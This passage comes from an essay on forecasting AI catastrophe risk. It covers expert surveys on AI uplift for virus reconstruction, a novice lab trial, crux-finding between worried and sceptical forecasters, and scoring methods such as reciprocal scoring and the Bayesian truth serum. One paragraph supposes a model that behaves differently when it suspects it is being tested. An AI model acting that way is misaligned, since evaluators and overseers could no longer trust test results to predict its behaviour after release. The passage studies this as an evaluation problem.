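A later survey gives reason to doubt that experts update this way. Some months after the o3 result, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The respondents were not the same people as before, and some may not have known about o3 or may have doubted the test's value. Still, experts may be poor at predicting what they will believe once a capability arrives. Researchers could check by asking the original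 respondents again.

The later survey mainly concerned a laboratory trial by the nonprofit Active Site. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with only the internet and others with AI models as well. About five people (6.6%) in the internet-only group completed all three core tasks, compared with about four (5.2%) in the group with AI. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It also used models from the summer of 2025, which are now far out of date. But it found no sign that the models' success on a hard written test had translated into help with laboratory work.

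Most forecasters had expected AI to help, with median forecasts of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, but the groups were small and the differences between them noisy. So forecasters who had mostly underestimated AI's test scores overestimated its usefulness to novices.

Parry and colleagues also checked whether the people who predicted the trial best had different views of the risk. The 15 most accurate gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, against 0.3% for the whole sample. Their answers were also somewhat closer together, with the middle half running from 0.01% to 0.725% (a 73-fold range), compared with 0.005% to 1% (a 200-fold range) for the whole sample. This is mild evidence that people who forecast more accurately also judge the risk better, but it comes from only 15 people, who still disagreed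 widely.

Few people changed their estimates much after learning the results. Of the 65 who took a follow-up survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters also considered hypothetical results for a repeat of the trial in 2026. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. These estimates lie close to a straight line that starts at 0.2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points for every extra 5% of novices who succeed. Forecasters therefore seem to have attributed about 0.2% to causes other than AI helping novices. The definition of an outbreak included accidental leaks from laboratories, for example. A complete estimate has to add up the risks from every cause, and a forecast of what AI can do for novices informs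 only one of them.

The 2025 study suggests that safeguards matter about as much as capability. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. Organisers should therefore ask evaluators about safeguards as well as capabilities. For example, they could ask whether suppliers will catch a batch of suspicious test orders, a question that could resolve within weeks.

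### Cruxes and conditional trees

Disagreement about capabilities also explains little of the gap between the worried and sceptical participants in an adversarial collaboration run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants looked for cruxes, which are short-run questions whose answers would change their minds. During the project, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of this movement had causes outside the project, as three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4.

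Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. They disagreed about when AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements correspond roughly to the four factors in the product.

Both groups gave AI about a 90% chance of outperforming people in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, so this part of the capability factor explains none of the gap between their final estimates. Dividing each estimate by 90% gives about 0.13% for the sceptics and 22% for the worried group, which still differ by a factor of about 170. Timing explains some of this difference. The worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics'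 was 2450.

The logarithmic score offers a way to measure how useful a crux is. Someone who believes that an event has probability $q$ expects a penalty of

$$H(q) = -q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q).$$

For example, a sceptic might put the risk at 1% and consider a question with a 20% chance of "yes". A "yes" would raise the sceptic's estimate to 3.37%, and a "no" would lower it to 0.41%. Learning the answer would reduce the expected penalty from 0.056 to $0.2H(0.0337)+0.8H(0.0041)=0.051$, so the answer is worth about 9% as much as knowing whether the catastrophe will happen. For at least half of the participants in each group, the institute found a question worth at least 5 to 10% by this measure.

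Popular questions are usually much less informative. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned their answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much knowing the answers to some of these would change their minds about extinction by 2100. The questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

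However, even the best new question was worth only 6.3% as much as knowing the outcome. It was about whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and meet an ineffectual response. The next best, at 3.6%, covered events such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. These questions are informative partly because a "yes" would itself be a disaster, or close to one, so an evaluator would not want to wait for such events to build a track record. The best platform question was worth 0.28%.

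Superforecasters found questions about concrete harms most informative, while experts also valued questions about AI alignment and advanced capabilities. This finding is tentative because there were only eight superforecasters, but it suggests that an evaluator's record on capability questions would matter more to people who are already worried than to sceptics.

### Would skill carry over to the other factors?

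The case for trusting a good record on all four factors is that the same forecasting habits help with any subject. A forecaster should look up how often similar things have happened, revise in small steps as evidence arrives, and avoid claiming more confidence than the evidence supports. Superforecasters predicted the laboratory trial better than virologists did, although the virologists knew far more about the work. That result is noisy, but we would expect it if general habits can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge.

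If an evaluator's mistakes have a common source, a record on capability can also reveal mistakes about the other factors. If the logarithms of every pair of errors in the earlier example (2, 3, 3 and 3) have a correlation of 0.5, the errors compound and the whole estimate is uncertain by a factor of 24. Learning the size and direction of the capability error then lets a reader partly correct the other three factors too, which reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 8.4. With independent errors, the same information reduced it only from 7.6 to 6.7.

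There is little evidence of such a correlation, and some evidence against it. The four factors have different causes. AI capability depends on computing power and training methods, attempts depend on people's motives, and the scale of the harm depends on things like hospitals and vaccines. A forecaster who came to expect more from AI after the benchmark results, and raised every forecast to match, would have done worse on the laboratory trial.

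Evaluators also get no feedback on the last steps, which may change how they forecast. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues cite research by Tetlock suggesting that forecasters make stronger, more theory-driven predictions when feedback is delayed. An evaluator may therefore estimate the chance of mass death less carefully than it forecasts next month's test result.

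A track record can also mislead about the risk that a model will cause harm on its own initiative, because the scored questions concern how the model behaves in tests. If the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, an evaluator could predict every result correctly and still be wrong about what it will do after release. Adding more questions of the same kind would make the record look more convincing without fixing this problem.

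A good capability record seems a weak reason to trust an evaluator's estimates of the other factors. A bad record is more informative, especially if it shows overconfidence. Suppose 25% of results exceed an evaluator's 95% upper bounds. If its errors are normally distributed, they are about 2.4 times as large as its bounds imply. If the evaluator is just as overconfident about everything else and says its catastrophe estimate is uncertain by a factor of 7.6, that factor should be 140. We can't check whether the overconfidence is the same for questions that never resolve, but there is no reason to expect less of it where nobody can correct the evaluator. The Forecasting Research Institute found a near-zero correlation between accuracy and risk estimates, but this doesn't count against using a record this way, because the finding concerned the size of people's estimates, not their stated uncertainty.

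### Grading answers by other people's answers

Some researchers have tried to score the unresolvable factors directly, by comparing each person's answer with other people's. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with strong records into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the smaller their squared error. The organisers can score any question, even one about the next century, as soon as both teams have answered.

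Forecasters are rewarded for any answer that everyone agrees on, but the hope is that they will try to find the truth because they expect the other team to do so. In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize if their answers match. They could win by all answering zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, and believe that anyone who does it will reach the same answer, their best strategy is to do it too.

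The method worked well on ordinary questions. Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast things like oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. They told one group they would score its forecasts against the outcomes, a second that they would compare its forecasts with superforecasters', and a third that accuracy would not matter. The first two groups were about equally accurate in their central forecasts, and both beat the third. On a measure that used each person's whole range of forecasts, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

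In a second study, two teams of about a dozen forecasters each estimated in August 2020 how many American lives various pandemic policies would save. Their rankings of the policies agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83. The teams also forecast COVID-19 deaths, which could later be checked. Their combined median was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The actual figures were about 379,000 for 2020 and 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021 alone.

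Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded the teams for this error. Write a forecaster's answer as $\theta+b+\varepsilon$, where $\theta$ is the truth, $b$ is an error that everyone shares and $\varepsilon$ is the forecaster's own error. In a large team the individual errors roughly cancel, so the other team's median is about $\theta+b$. The penalty is then

$$\big((\theta+b+\varepsilon)-(\theta+b)\big)^2=\varepsilon^2,$$

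and the shared error disappears from it. A forecaster who somehow knew the truth and reported $\theta$ would receive a penalty of $b^2$. Someone who had predicted 317,000 deaths for the whole of 2021, which was still too low, would have scored far worse than someone who said 110,000. The mathematical argument that the method rewards accuracy avoids this problem by assuming that everyone's information is unbiased. That assumption would have failed for AI progress, which most forecasters underestimated.

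The choice of panel can also determine which catastrophe estimate scores best. An evaluator would do best to say about 0.12% if compared with the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, and 20% if compared with the worried group.

Evidence that the other team lacks does not improve a forecaster's score, which is a further problem for evaluators with deep access to a model. Karger, Monrad and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. With four rival evaluators, it is 66%. If they all missed it, the score would encourage the best-informed evaluator to leave what it had learned out of its forecast.

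The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, is kinder to unpopular opinions. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain that each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of people will choose each answer. An answer's score is

$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{share of people who gave the answer}}{\text{geometric mean of the predicted shares}}\right).$$

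Evaluators score higher for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose 40% of evaluators say that a model's catastrophic risk is above 1%, when the group predicted, on average, that 25% would. Those 40% score 0.47. The other 60% score −0.18 if the average prediction for their answer was 72%.

People can expect to do better under this score by answering honestly, because they tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who thinks the risk is high will expect that view to be more common than others predict, and so will expect it to score well. The proof also assumes that everyone has the same prior beliefs, and that the group is too large for one person's answer to affect the share of people holding each view. With five evaluators, one changed answer would move those shares by 20 percentage points.

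Weaver and Prelec tested the method by asking people which names and terms they recognised, a third of which were made up. People paid according to their truth-serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of the fakes than a control group did, even when they could earn an extra 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. The score therefore encouraged honesty without using a list of the fakes. But an honest estimate of catastrophic risk can still be badly wrong, unlike an honest report of not recognising a name.

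For example, suppose the risk really is above 1%, but nearly everyone has relied on the same reassuring tests. If 90% of people answer "below", and the average prediction of that share was 80%, they each score 0.12. The 10% who correctly answer "above" each score −0.64, because the average prediction of their share was 19%.

The truth serum may be more useful inside a large developer than for ranking evaluators. Several hundred employees might have reasons to sound more confident about a new model than they are, and its payments would encourage them to say what they think. The developer would learn how worried its staff are, though the same tests may have misled all of them.
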